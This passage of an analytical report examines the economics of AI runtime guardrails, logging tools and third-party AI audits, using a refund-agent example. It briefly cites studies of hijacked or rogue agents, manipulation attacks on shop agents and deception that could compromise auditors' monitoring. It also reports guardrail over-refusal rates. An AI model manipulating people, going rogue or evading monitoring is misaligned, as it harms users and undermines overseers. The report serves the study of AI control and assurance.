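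Other services, such as Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and Google's Model Armor, charge for control directly, by the amount of text they check. In December 2024 AWS set the price of Bedrock's content filters at $0.15 per 1,000 text units, each of up to 1,000 characters. At that price, screening one short message and one short reply per task would cost the refund shop $300 a month. Screening all 10 KB of every step would cost $15,000, more than any of the five platforms would charge for logging.

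When a check results in a block, a cloud provider loses revenue from the model calls that would have followed, much as Arize loses revenue from some spans. But the provider charges for the check either way, so it earns more as the customer runs more checks.

Datadog sells its scanner for sensitive data in two modes, which allows an unusually close comparison between inspection and control. One mode costs $0.03 per GB and looks for items such as card numbers in a 10% sample of the customer's data. The other costs $0.30 per GB, scans all the data, and can mask what it finds. Customers who want masking have to turn sampling off, because the scanner can't mask data it hasn't scanned.

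The mode that acts on the data therefore brings in ten times as much revenue as the mode that only reports. But Datadog also has to do ten times as much scanning, so its profit may not rise in proportion. Masking a record is a milder intervention than refusing a payment, and masking one by mistake is much less likely to upset a customer. Still, control sells in greater volume than inspection here.

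Other security products follow the same pattern. In its March 2026 price list, Datadog charged $10 per million runs to trace a customer's serverless functions (small programs that a cloud provider runs on demand) and the same $10 to watch them for threats. Its automation product, which customers could use to block attacks at AWS's web firewall, cost 10 cents per automated response. By comparison, Arize would charge about half a cent for the seven steps that don't run when a guardrail stops a refund task.

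Dynatrace, Arize's buyer, charges for application protection based on how much memory the protected system has. Protecting a server with 16 GiB costs about $26 a month, regardless of how many attacks the product blocks.

These examples count against the idea that usage billing favours inspection. Sellers can charge for each check as easily as for each log. If evaluation and observability vendors still build less control than their customers need, the reason is probably another financial consideration, such as the cost of delays and false positives.

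### What volume prices did to security logs

Security teams have paid for logs by volume for much longer than AI teams, and their experience suggests that this pricing can discourage inspection too. Many companies search their logs for signs of an attack with a security information and event management (SIEM) system. Datadog's SIEM cost $5 per million events in March 2026. At that price, a company that produced a billion events a day would pay $150,000 a month, and it could halve the bill by leaving out the noisiest half of its logs.

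Datadog's storage advice gives some idea of which logs get less monitoring to save money. The company sells a standard tier at $1.70 per million events for 15 days and a cheaper tier, Flex, at $0.05 per million events a month plus a charge for computing. It recommends the standard tier for infrastructure, application and operational logs, and Flex for historical investigations and for security, audit and compliance. Flex does not support Datadog's ordinary alerts, so a customer who follows this advice and buys nothing else can search its security logs after a break-in but will not get an alert from them when one happens. This is only what Datadog recommends, and customers may have stopped logging different things.

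AI vendors now give similar advice. Langfuse tells customers who want a smaller bill to sample fewer traces or log only essential data. If the refund shop kept a random 10% of its tasks, its Langfuse bill would fall from $966 to $278 a month, and it would lose the records of about 90 of its 100 wrong refunds. The shop would save less than $8 for each of those lost records, which looks like a bad bargain if a record helps it recover even a small part of $360. The same decision would save about $83 per lost record at Arize's prices, and a shop that rarely gets its money back could reasonably stop logging.

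## The cost and liability of checks that can block a live system

Charging by volume gives vendors little reason to avoid blocking, so if something deters them, it is more likely to be the cost. A logging tool can receive its data a minute late without anyone noticing, but an agent can't continue until the guardrail returns a result. If the guardrail is slow, offline or wrong, the refund shop's customers notice immediately.

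### Delay

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that Uber runs on its own customer-facing agents. It checks each user's message before it reaches the agent and each reply before it reaches the user. Uber wanted 90% of these checks to finish within 100 milliseconds. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic could not meet that target consistently because every request had to travel to an outside server, so Uber ran a freely available model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on its own machines.

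The model only outputs "allow" or "block", and about 93% of each prompt is identical text that the servers can process once and reuse. On a single accelerator, a chip that runs AI models, 90% of calls finished within about 61 ms at up to 50 requests a second, excluding network delays.

Less specialised checks can take far longer. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a test of NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit, placed in front of a model that looks for attacks hidden in security logs. The toolkit raised the share of attacks caught from 25% to 94.5% and wrongly blocked only one harmless log in 1,000. But the median delay rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, because each request that passed needed three model calls in a row. In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026), the fastest language model judging agents' tool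 calls took about half a second, and two-stage checks took nearly three seconds.

A check before each of the refund agent's 10 steps would add about 0.6 seconds to a task at Uber's speed, 5 seconds at half a second per check, and more than two minutes with the slow toolkit. Customers would probably not notice a delay of 0.6 seconds, but many would not wait more than two minutes.

Network delay is now a bigger obstacle to fast checks than the models are. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a median latency of 14.3 ms for a compact guard model, while *Reflex-Guard* (2026) puts the network delay of commercial moderation services at 100 to 300 ms. A vendor with a very fast model can therefore still be slow if customers have to send it their data. This favours cloud providers, which already handle the requests, and customers who run the check themselves.

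Producing a record of a decision can also take longer than making the decision. In *RealGuard* (2026), small guard models took 29 to 68 ms to classify a message directly, and turning a model's hidden reasoning into a readable record for auditors added 218 to 245 ms. A seller could avoid most of that delay by writing the record after letting the request through.

### When harm is rare

Even a fast and fairly accurate check can do more harm than good if most of what it examines is harmless. Suppose a wave of fraud raises the shop's wrong refunds from 100 a month to 1,000, or 0.1% of its million monthly tasks. A check that blocks 90% of wrong refunds and 1% of harmless tasks would stop 900 wrong refunds and 9,990 harmless tasks, or about 11 harmless tasks for each wrong refund. A wrong refund costs the shop $360, so the check is worthwhile only if blocking a harmless task costs less than about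 $32.

The result changes a great deal with small changes in the assumptions:

| Situation | Harmful tasks stopped | Harmless tasks stopped | Highest acceptable cost of a false refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful tasks, one check per task | 900 | 9,990 | $32 |
| Only 100 harmful tasks | 90 | 9,999 | $3 |
| False positive rate of 0.1% instead of 1% | 900 | 999 | $324 |
| A check at each of 10 steps | 900 | 95,522 | $3 |
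| A check only on the 200,000 tasks with a refund | 900 | 1,990 | $163 |

The fourth row assumes that errors at different steps are independent. A harmless task then has a 0.99^10, or about 90.4%, chance of passing all 10 checks, so about 9.6% of harmless tasks are interrupted. In practice, errors probably cluster, because a conversation that looks odd at one step tends to look odd at the next. The true figure is likely between 1% and 9.6%.

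The last row assumes that a fifth of tasks involve a refund, and it shows why a buyer may prefer to check less. The shop doesn't need to check whether its agent may look up an order. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through similar arithmetic for AI impersonation and points out that limiting checks to high-value decisions makes a larger share of the alerts true.

A false positive rate of 1% is achievable. Pal and colleagues report that Uber's guardrail wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate traffic and wrongly allows less than 2% of what it should stop. Other detectors make many more mistakes. In *StepShield* (2026), a language model acting as a judge caught 95.4% of rogue agents but also flagged 5.6% of the others. About 60% of its alerts were correct in a test where 8.1% of agents were rogue. If only 0.1% had been rogue, the same judge would have raised about 59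 false alerts for every correct one.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem. One detector scored well on a standard accuracy measure that ignores how common attacks are. When 2% of runs were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for each true one. If 0.1% of runs were attacks, only one alert in 250 would be true.

False positives also reduce how much work agents finish. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guardrails on agents that control robots. Without a guardrail, the agent completed 61.87% of its safe tasks. With one guardrail that wrongly flagged 26.76% of safe instructions, it completed 45.15%. Giving that guardrail the robot's camera image lowered its false positive rate to 18.12% and raised completion to 50.67%.

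A guardrail can be worth having even if it blocks some legitimate work. *AgentGuard* (2026) found that a guard on a coding agent lowered the completion rate for harmless work from 49% to 42%, though the difference was not statistically significant. The share of tasks that the agent finished without faults while handling planted attacks correctly rose from 21.7% to 35%.

### Why monitor mode is easier to live with

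In monitor mode, the check in the worked example would raise the same 10,890 flags without refusing anyone. Only 8.3% of the flags would be right, which is poor for blocking tasks but excellent for finding ones to review. A reviewer would expect to find about 83 wrong refunds in 1,000 flagged tasks, compared with one in 1,000 random tasks. The shop could also review only the largest flagged refunds, since a false flag does no harm if nobody reads it.

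The shop could also hold flagged refunds until a person has reviewed them, so an honest customer flagged by mistake would face a delay instead of losing the refund. At five minutes per review and $30 an hour, checking every flag would cost about $27,000 a month and save up to $324,000. With only 100 wrong refunds a month, the reviews would cost about $25,000 and save up to $32,400, leaving little to pay for the guardrail itself.

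Monitor mode can also be a step towards blocking. Uber first runs new rules on sampled traffic without enforcing them, compares them with the current rules, and then lets them block a limited share of traffic. Monitor mode is a problem for the buyer mainly when it becomes permanent, as has often happened with web firewalls.

### Integration, support and downtime

General-purpose guardrails have particular trouble with agents like the shop's, whose legitimate work looks risky. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that 43.6% of 307 manually reviewed false positives were harmless uses of sensitive tools. A legitimate refund is this kind of use. To tell a legitimate refund from a bad one, a guardrail needs the order value, the returns policy and probably the customer's history, and every shop stores these differently.

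Uber's experience shows some of the work these checks involve. The company keeps a separate list of permitted behaviour for each agent. A language model drafts the list from the agent's code and product documents, but a person must approve every change before it goes live, and the list needs revising whenever the agent gains a new function. After Uber studied the errors and revised its lists once, the share of out-of-scope requests detected in its benchmark rose from 83.3% to 93.5%, with almost no change in false positives. Adding a list of forbidden behaviour helped less than expected, because it caught only slightly more of these requests and raised the false positive rate from 3.6% to 8.2%.

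Generic defences may achieve little without such work. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated shop against customers who tried to talk them into forbidden actions, such as sending a refund to an unapproved gift card. Two defences reduced the agents' failure rate by only about 8% to 9% on average. They also did not consistently improve a score that credits agents for refusing attacks only to the extent that they complete similar legitimate tasks.

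Support is another fixed cost. A broken dashboard can often wait until morning, but a guardrail that starts blocking every refund at 2 a.m. needs fixing immediately. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees before holidays and sickness. At $150,000 each, that would cost over $600,000 a year, more than the revenue from five customers who each pay $10,000 a month. Cloud providers and established monitoring companies already have such staff, so this cost falls mostly on start-ups.

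Vendors' uptime promises do not very clearly reflect the difference between services in the path of live requests and services that only monitor or inspect. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* sets a 99.9% uptime target for its model service, and the *Amazon CloudWatch Service Level Agreement* sets the same target for its logging service. Google Cloud promises 99.99% for the global version of its web firewall, which sits in the path of requests, but only 99.5% for the regional version. Google Cloud's *Service Level Agreement* for Security Command Center, a product for inspecting security, promises 99.9%. LangChain's *Support Plans* offer 99.5% for LangSmith when it runs in the customer's own cloud.

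At 99.9% uptime, a service can be down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month, during which the refund agent would handle about 1,000 tasks. The shop may lose the records of those tasks if the logging tool fails, but if the guardrail fails, it has to stop the agent or let it run unchecked. Stopping the agent would turn away about 1,000 customers, while letting it run would allow about one harmful task, even at the higher fraud rate. Letting it run looks much better for the shop, unless attackers can detect or cause the failure.

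### What vendors agree to pay for

The contracts protect sellers from most of the cost of their guardrails' mistakes. The Bedrock agreement counts only requests to its models that return a server error, and it does not mention guardrails. A guardrail could therefore take 10 seconds to answer, or block every legitimate refund, without counting against AWS's target. When AWS misses that target, the customer gets a credit against future bills, starting at 10% of that month's charges. If the shop's only charge were the $300 a month for screening its customers' messages and the agent's replies, the credit would start at $30.

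Under its broader customer agreement, AWS provides services "as is" and excludes liability for lost profits and unavailability. It caps most other claims at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, which for the shop would be $3,600, or the cost of ten wrong refunds. If one of the shop's customers sued AWS over how the shop used the service, the shop would generally have to defend AWS.

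Companies that sell inspection tools have similar protection. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reports that LangChain also limits claims to 12 months of fees and excludes lost profits. The shop would pay LangChain over $5,000 a month for logging, so LangChain's cap would be about $62,000. That is 17 times AWS's cap, even though LangChain only records and AWS blocks.

Guardrail specialists specify in their contracts who bears the risk of missed attacks. SafePrompt's *Terms of Service* limit the company's liability for a missed attack to the past 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. Cisco's *Offer Description AI Defense* does not promise protection against all attacks, and makes the customer responsible for choosing the guardrails and deciding what to do with their results. A customer that turns on blocking would therefore struggle to hold Cisco responsible for a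 false refusal.

Older security services deal with wrong blocks more directly. BT automatically isolates a customer's infected computers only if the customer has signed a policy listing the computers it may isolate, and it accepts no responsibility for the effect on them. Some vendors accept liability for missed attacks. CrowdStrike (2021) offered a warranty with Falcon Complete, a security service its own staff operate. The warranty paid certain expenses after a security incident, up to a cap. A company that runs the control itself can take on this risk more easily because it doesn't depend on the customer to set the control up properly.

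These terms suggest that liability contributes little to any bias towards inspection. In the earlier invented example, a possible $1 million claim cost the guardrail seller an average of $1,000 a month. A cap of 12 months' fees would limit the claim to $120,000 and reduce the expected cost to $120 a month. The seller would then keep $3,880 a month instead of $3,000, still well below the $7,000 from logging. Almost all of the remaining difference would come from serving and support. Large customers may negotiate higher caps, and courts may not enforce every exclusion, but under the standard terms the buyer bears most of the loss.

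The vendor can still lose the customer, or its reputation, as CrowdStrike's 2024 outage showed. But buyers find it hard to compare guardrails before an incident. When Cisco launched guardrails based on technology from a start-up it had bought, an analyst quoted by Pariseau asked what the false positive and false negative rates were. Cisco's terms forbid customers from publishing performance results without its written permission, which makes that question harder to answer and worsens the lemons problem.

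### How each business grows

Logging scales well because storing another record costs little and most records can wait. If a shop's traffic rises to five times its average on a Saturday evening, a logging vendor can let the data queue, but a guardrail vendor needs enough computing power ready to handle the peak, even if much of it is idle on Monday morning. In one customer-hosted installation, Cisco puts its guardrail models on separate machines so that they don't compete with the models serving users.

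Whether a guardrail vendor can recover these costs depends on how it charges. Cisco sells AI Defense by the application and assumes up to 10 million queries a year for each. If the refund agent checked every step, it would use that allowance in a month. Even one check per task would exceed it over a year. Under Cisco's terms, Cisco and the customer would then try in good faith to resolve the excess. Until they do, each extra check adds to Cisco's costs but not to its revenue, so this kind of pricing gives a vendor a reason to discourage thorough checking. AWS charges for each piece of text, so it has a reason to encourage thorough checking.

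Audits don't get much more expensive as traffic grows. An auditor who spent five minutes on each refund could review about 100 a day, so a sample of 1,000 would take 10 days whether the agent handled 1 million tasks or 100 million. The estimate would be about as accurate in both cases. But a second client would need another 10 days of an auditor's time. A guardrail falls somewhere in between. One model can serve many clients, as Uber's serves many agents, but somebody still has to write and maintain each client's rules.

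### Free models and cheap judges

Guardrail vendors also compete with free products. Meta gives away the Llama Guard models, and OpenAI offers developers a free moderation endpoint, an online service that checks content for categories such as violence and hate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, judge text against a policy that the user writes. None of these products comes with the shop's order data, so they put the most pressure on the price of generic content filters and push paid vendors towards the custom work that is hardest to scale.

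A free model still costs money to run. The refund agent takes about four steps a second on average, which one accelerator should be able to handle, although the shop's long records would take longer to process than Uber's mostly repeated prompts. At an assumed $3 an hour, the accelerator would cost $2,160 a month, or twice as much with a spare. AWS would charge $15,000 to screen the full record of every step, so a shop that wanted that could save money by running a free model. A shop that screened only one short message and reply per task would pay AWS $300, which is less than the free model would cost to run. Free models are therefore likely to take large customers from vendors before small ones.

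Paid vendors can charge for better quality, but the evidence that their guardrails are better is inconsistent. In one test in the legal domain in *Poly-Guard* (2025), Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 63% of harmless requests, compared with 11% for Amazon's paid guardrail. The smallest of Google's free ShieldGemma models flagged none. Yet *TRACE* (2026) found that ShieldGemma models consistently blocked far too much safe content. Error rates evidently depend on the test, so buyers would need to try each guardrail on their own traffic. A free Mozilla.ai library can make this easier by letting programmers call different guardrails through the same interface, although its page on the commercial product *Lakera Guard* lists no benchmark results yet.

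Small judge models have made it much cheaper to check everything. Galileo, the evaluation company that Cisco bought, developed a family of these models called Luna-2. Lin, in *Splunk Observability + Galileo*, advertises them as cheap enough to evaluate production traffic continuously, and says Galileo can block prompts and harmful outputs in under 200 ms. At the $0.0005 per run assumed earlier for a small judge, grading every step would cost the shop $5,000 a month, a thirtieth of what LangChain's ready-made judge would cost.

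A company that sells live scoring with a judge this fast already has much of the technology for a guardrail. But live scoring can also use a slower, more capable model, because no customer is waiting for the result. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) notes that speed and volume requirements make the largest models impractical as judges in agent systems, so a guardrail may have to use a weaker judge.

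Running two checks in sequence can reduce that disadvantage. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic screens conversations for help with weapons such as biological and chemical ones. In one version, a small model screened everything and passed about 10% of the traffic to a larger one. A later version starts with a check that needs even less computing because it reuses calculations the main model has already made. This version costs less than a fortieth as much as running a large classifier on everything. In a trial on live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests without blocking them. An earlier system had refused 0.38% and added 23% to computing costs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar design for Google's models.

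Some vendors avoid model judges altogether. Pretxt, a start-up, uses a more rule-like engine that it says can be up to 60 times faster (Wheatley, 2026, *With $5M in funding, Pretxt launches runtime oversight layer*).

### Engineering or incentives

Neither Uber nor Anthropic built its guardrail to sell, so their systems help separate engineering limits from sales incentives. Both companies block live traffic, which shows that a well-resourced company can do it with tolerable delays and few false refusals. But Uber's guardrail reads only the user's messages and the agent's final replies. Pal and colleagues leave checking the tool calls in between to future work. If the refund agent used this guardrail, a $400 refund could go through as long as the conversation looked normal. Uber has no sales incentive to leave this gap, so it is more likely there because tool calls are hard to check.

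The shortage of controls that require judgement therefore seems to come mostly from engineering difficulty and the rarity of the harms, which would burden even a seller with perfect incentives. Simple limits are already easy to buy or write. Incentives probably matter more for work after installation, such as adapting a guardrail to each customer and reducing its false positives, because that work is expensive for the seller, while standard contracts leave the buyer to pay for most of the mistakes.

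This balance may not last. As fast judges become cheaper, technical difficulty will explain less of any remaining gap. If companies that already sell live scoring still do not offer blocking at a reasonable price in a few years, there will be a much stronger case that their business models are holding them back.

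## How audit firms are paid and what independence rules allow them to sell

Unlike a guardrail vendor, an audit firm can work at its own pace. It agrees on a fee for one engagement, sends staff to do the work and gives an opinion at the end. Its main cost is its staff's time.

Suppose the refund shop pays $50,000 for an audit that takes 30 staff days, 10 of them spent reviewing 1,000 refunds. If each day costs the audit firm $1,200, the firm keeps $14,000. If it reviewed only 100 refunds, it would save nine days and keep $24,800. The shop might not notice the difference in the report, but if one refund in 2,000 is wrong, the chance of finding at least one wrong refund would fall from 39% to 5%. A fixed fee therefore rewards auditors for testing less, unless somebody checks their work.

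The opinion covers a date or a past period. If the shop replaces its agent the day after the audit ends, the opinion does not apply to the new agent. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that for the most capable AI systems, an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

Auditors usually limit their liability by contract, and the narrow scope of an opinion limits it further. But they often have far less capital than the AI developers they might examine, and *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that this may lead them to turn down work on the riskiest systems, where an independent opinion would be most valuable. The paper also points out that a client could sue over an honest but damaging report. Fear of liability can therefore make auditors more lenient as well as more careful.

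### Why auditors may not run what they check

Ethics codes for accountants treat self-review as a threat to independence, because people are poor judges of their own work. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, turned part of this principle into law. A firm that audits a public company's accounts may not also keep its books, perform management functions for it or design its financial information systems. Securities and Exchange Commission rules also generally bar the auditor from operating those systems.

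If an audit firm had set the refund shop's $500 cap, it could not report that the cap was too high without criticising its own decision. If it also ran the guardrail, it would have approved every refund in the sample it was reviewing. Part of audit firms' tendency to favour inspection is therefore intended, and would remain however clients paid.

The Sarbanes-Oxley restriction covers auditors of public companies' accounts, so it would not apply to a review of an AI agent at a small private shop. It also limits only what a firm sells to the companies it audits. An audit firm could build a guardrail and sell it to other companies, although each sale might prevent the firm from auditing the buyer later.

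*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes similar boundaries for auditors of advanced AI, including a strict separation between assurance and consulting. Lead auditors would hold no direct shares in the company they audit, and people moving between auditors and AI companies would wait out a cooling-off period. Audit firms would also avoid depending heavily on one client. In other fields, the usual warning level is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but the paper suggests that AI may need a higher one because there are so few frontier developers.

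Advice is harder to classify. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes audits, which mostly look for faults after deployment, from assurance, which continues throughout a system's life and helps to improve it. Its template for an assurance report includes recommendations. An assurer can recommend a lower refund cap and leave the decision to the shop, but if it writes the new rule and returns next year to test it, it has a self-review problem. This will happen more often as assurers do more to improve the systems they assess.

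### Lenient findings in Gujarat

An auditor that prefers inspecting to blocking doesn't necessarily prefer good news, and could still inspect honestly. The best evidence that payment by the client leads to dishonest inspection comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in Gujarat, India, have had to hire private auditors, who measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. The rules required auditors to have technical qualifications and renew their certification every two years, and barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

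Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half for a new arrangement with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
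- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

At plants that still chose and paid their own auditors, 7% of audit readings for particulates, an air pollutant, were over the legal limit. When engineers repeated the measurements, 59% were over. Auditors reported 73% of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, the new arrangement made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance.

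Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Higher fees alone probably don't explain it either, since measuring properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while average pay rose by only 21,000. The trial introduced the changes as a package, so its results don't separate the effect of changing who paid from the effect of checking the auditors' work.

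Plants in the new arrangement also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, and the dirtiest plants improved most. The auditors couldn't shut plants down themselves, but they reported to a regulator that could, and about 10% of the plants had lost their water or electricity at least once as a penalty in the year before the trial. Honest inspection can therefore prevent harm when somebody acts on the findings. An honest audit of an AI system might achieve much less if no regulator or customer would respond to a bad result.

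### Certificates for websites

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) is a study of privacy seals that websites paid to display. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, charged sites up to $7,999 a year, but only if it certified them. Of 924 sites with its seal, 50 (5.4%) failed automated safety tests for problems such as spam and unwanted software, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years.

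A rival scheme, BBBOnLine, also charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year, but only three of its 287 sites failed. It checked applicants in more detail than TRUSTe, which relied mostly on what applicants reported about themselves. Certifiers paid by the companies they certify are therefore not always lax. But TRUSTe's approach was much easier to expand. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and later stopped accepting new ones.

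TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a certificate and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true even if its members were worse than average, because dubious sites have the most to gain from a seal. A better objection is that the safety tests covered behaviour that TRUSTe's rules did not restrict, such as sending hundreds of emails a week. Edelman also sat on the advisory board of the company that ran the tests. The study shows that the seal was a poor guide to safety, but not how much of that was due to the fee.

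### Audits of hiring tools in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools covered by the law to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. In US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

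None of the three duties requires an employer to stop using a tool with a bad ratio, although other discrimination laws might. The city created a market for inspection by requiring it, so audit firms' preferences explain little about why they sell it here.

Few employers publish audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. Some of the others may not have been breaking the law, because Local Law 144 covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and outsiders usually can't tell whether an employer uses one. Enforcement has also been weak. According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, the city agency found one problem among 32 companies, while the state comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential breaches in the same group.

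For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every report they could find by November 2024, 44 reports covering 116 audits. Three firms produced over half of the reports. In such a small market, employers may more easily learn which auditors are least demanding, but each firm might also have more of a reputation to protect.

The city's rules largely leave auditors to decide how to gain access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024). Some use that freedom to do more than the minimum. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), based on the work of practising auditors, treats checks of governance and risk assessment as prerequisites for a rigorous analysis of the ratios. Others are trying to reduce the work involved. In *What we learned while automating bias detection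 in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their audit firm, Eticas, built to help employers comply. With such software, audit firms could sell subscriptions instead of billing by the hour.

These studies show that an employer can often avoid an unfavourable finding without a lenient auditor, by deciding that the law doesn't apply or by publishing nothing. Unlike the Gujarat trial, they have no independent measurements to compare with the auditors' figures, so they can't establish whether auditors are lenient.

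### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* tries to prevent thin or lenient audits. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much an auditor's conclusion depends on trusting the company. The cost estimates are the paper's own and very rough.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Ability to query several versions of a model and switch some safeguards off; limited internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
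| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to a model's workings; samples of logs; records of decisions; staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Checks on the hardware; tamper-evident logs; unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

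The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It counts the research organisation METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026, the paper said that AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

At the higher levels, auditors examine the whole company because a correct finding about one system can still mislead. An auditor might approve a company's public chatbot without examining an internal version that has fewer safeguards. Settings can also differ between the test and the live system. If an auditor tested the refund agent with a $100 cap while the live agent had a $500 cap, the conclusion could be wrong even if every measurement was right. At AAL-2, auditors have to verify that the system they examine is the one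 in use.

Companies worry about giving such access because an auditor could leak a model or its training methods. The paper suggests secure environments where auditors can run tests without taking anything away. These would also stop the company from watching the tests and preparing for them next time. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it.

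### Whether continuous assurance is runtime control

The paper proposes more frequent checks for things that change faster. Auditors would review governance once or twice a year, examine new models and serious incidents as they arise, and use software to monitor a system's behaviour and settings continuously. Certificates would automatically become invalid when an important assumption no longer held.

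For the refund shop, monitoring software might detect that somebody had raised the cap from $100 to $500. It would alert the auditor, who would suspend the shop's certificate. But the shop would issue refunds without waiting for the auditor, so this is still offline inspection.

An auditor's certificate could become part of a control if, for example, a business customer programmed its AI gateway to reject any model whose certificate had lapsed. The gateway would do the blocking, and the customer would be responsible for it. If an AI company had to wait for its auditor's approval before releasing a model, the auditor would come closer to exercising control directly. But the auditor would then share responsibility for the release, which is the kind of management role that independence rules are meant to prevent.

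An auditor can test a guardrail without operating it. For example, the auditor can send bad refund requests to a copy of the shop's system and count how many get through. If the guardrail blocks all 300 requests in a random sample, the auditor can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of requests like those. The auditor can then check whether the live guardrail has the same settings, whether it is in blocking mode and who can turn it off. Attackers may try something the sample did not include, so *Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for testing safeguards under strong adversarial pressure.

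Audits of this kind could increase sales of runtime controls. A shop that fails an audit because it has no working refund limit has a reason to buy or build one. Auditors don't sell these controls themselves, but that matters less as they do more testing of whether controls work.

### Who else could pay

Changing who pays auditors might make them more honest, but their job would still be inspection. An appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing* discusses payment by insurers, regulator-managed funds, business customers in high-risk sectors, an industry levy, or a combination of these. It describes insurers and regulators as the most promising payers because they benefit more from accurate findings than from a satisfied client.

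The cost need not be a serious obstacle. Annual AAL-2 audits of ten developers would cost about $10 million at the paper's lower estimate. If their combined revenue were $20 billion, a 0.05% levy on it would cover the audits. Choosing the auditors would be harder. A central fund would do little for independence if each developer could still pick a lenient firm. Gujarat's trial combined central payment with random assignment, but random assignment is harder in a field with few qualified auditors, some of whom specialise in a single risk such as biological weapons.

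The appendix recommends no particular model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Elsewhere the paper calls for progress towards the alternatives by the end of 2026, and at AAL-3 it requires that someone other than the audited company pay the auditor. It also proposes an oversight body that could inspect auditors' work and withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that Sarbanes-Oxley created for financial auditors. But under that Act, companies still pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator supported making companies change auditors regularly, but the Act did not require it.

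### SOC 2 and the software that prepares audits

The first audit most AI start-ups encounter is SOC 2, which business customers often ask for before they buy. An independent accounting firm examines and reports on a company's controls over its customers' data. A Type I report assesses the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report also assesses whether they worked over a period, usually several months. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but companies choose whether to include processing integrity, the category closest to whether an agent refunds the right amount. The refund shop could therefore have a clean SOC 2 report even if its agent paid out $400 on a $40 refund.

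Compliance-automation companies sell software that gathers the evidence for these reports, for example by checking daily that staff accounts use two-step login. This splits the work between a software company that sells subscriptions and an accounting firm that signs the opinion. The software side can grow large. Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* estimates annual recurring revenue of about $220 million for Vanta when it raised money in 2025, $98 million for Drata that January, and $9 million for Oneleet that September.

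Having different firms sell the software and issue the audit opinion should protect the auditor's independence, but the auditor can become dependent on the software company if that company finds auditors for its customers. The auditor then has to please both the client and the software company, which wants quick, predictable approvals and may control far more of the auditor's future work than any single client.

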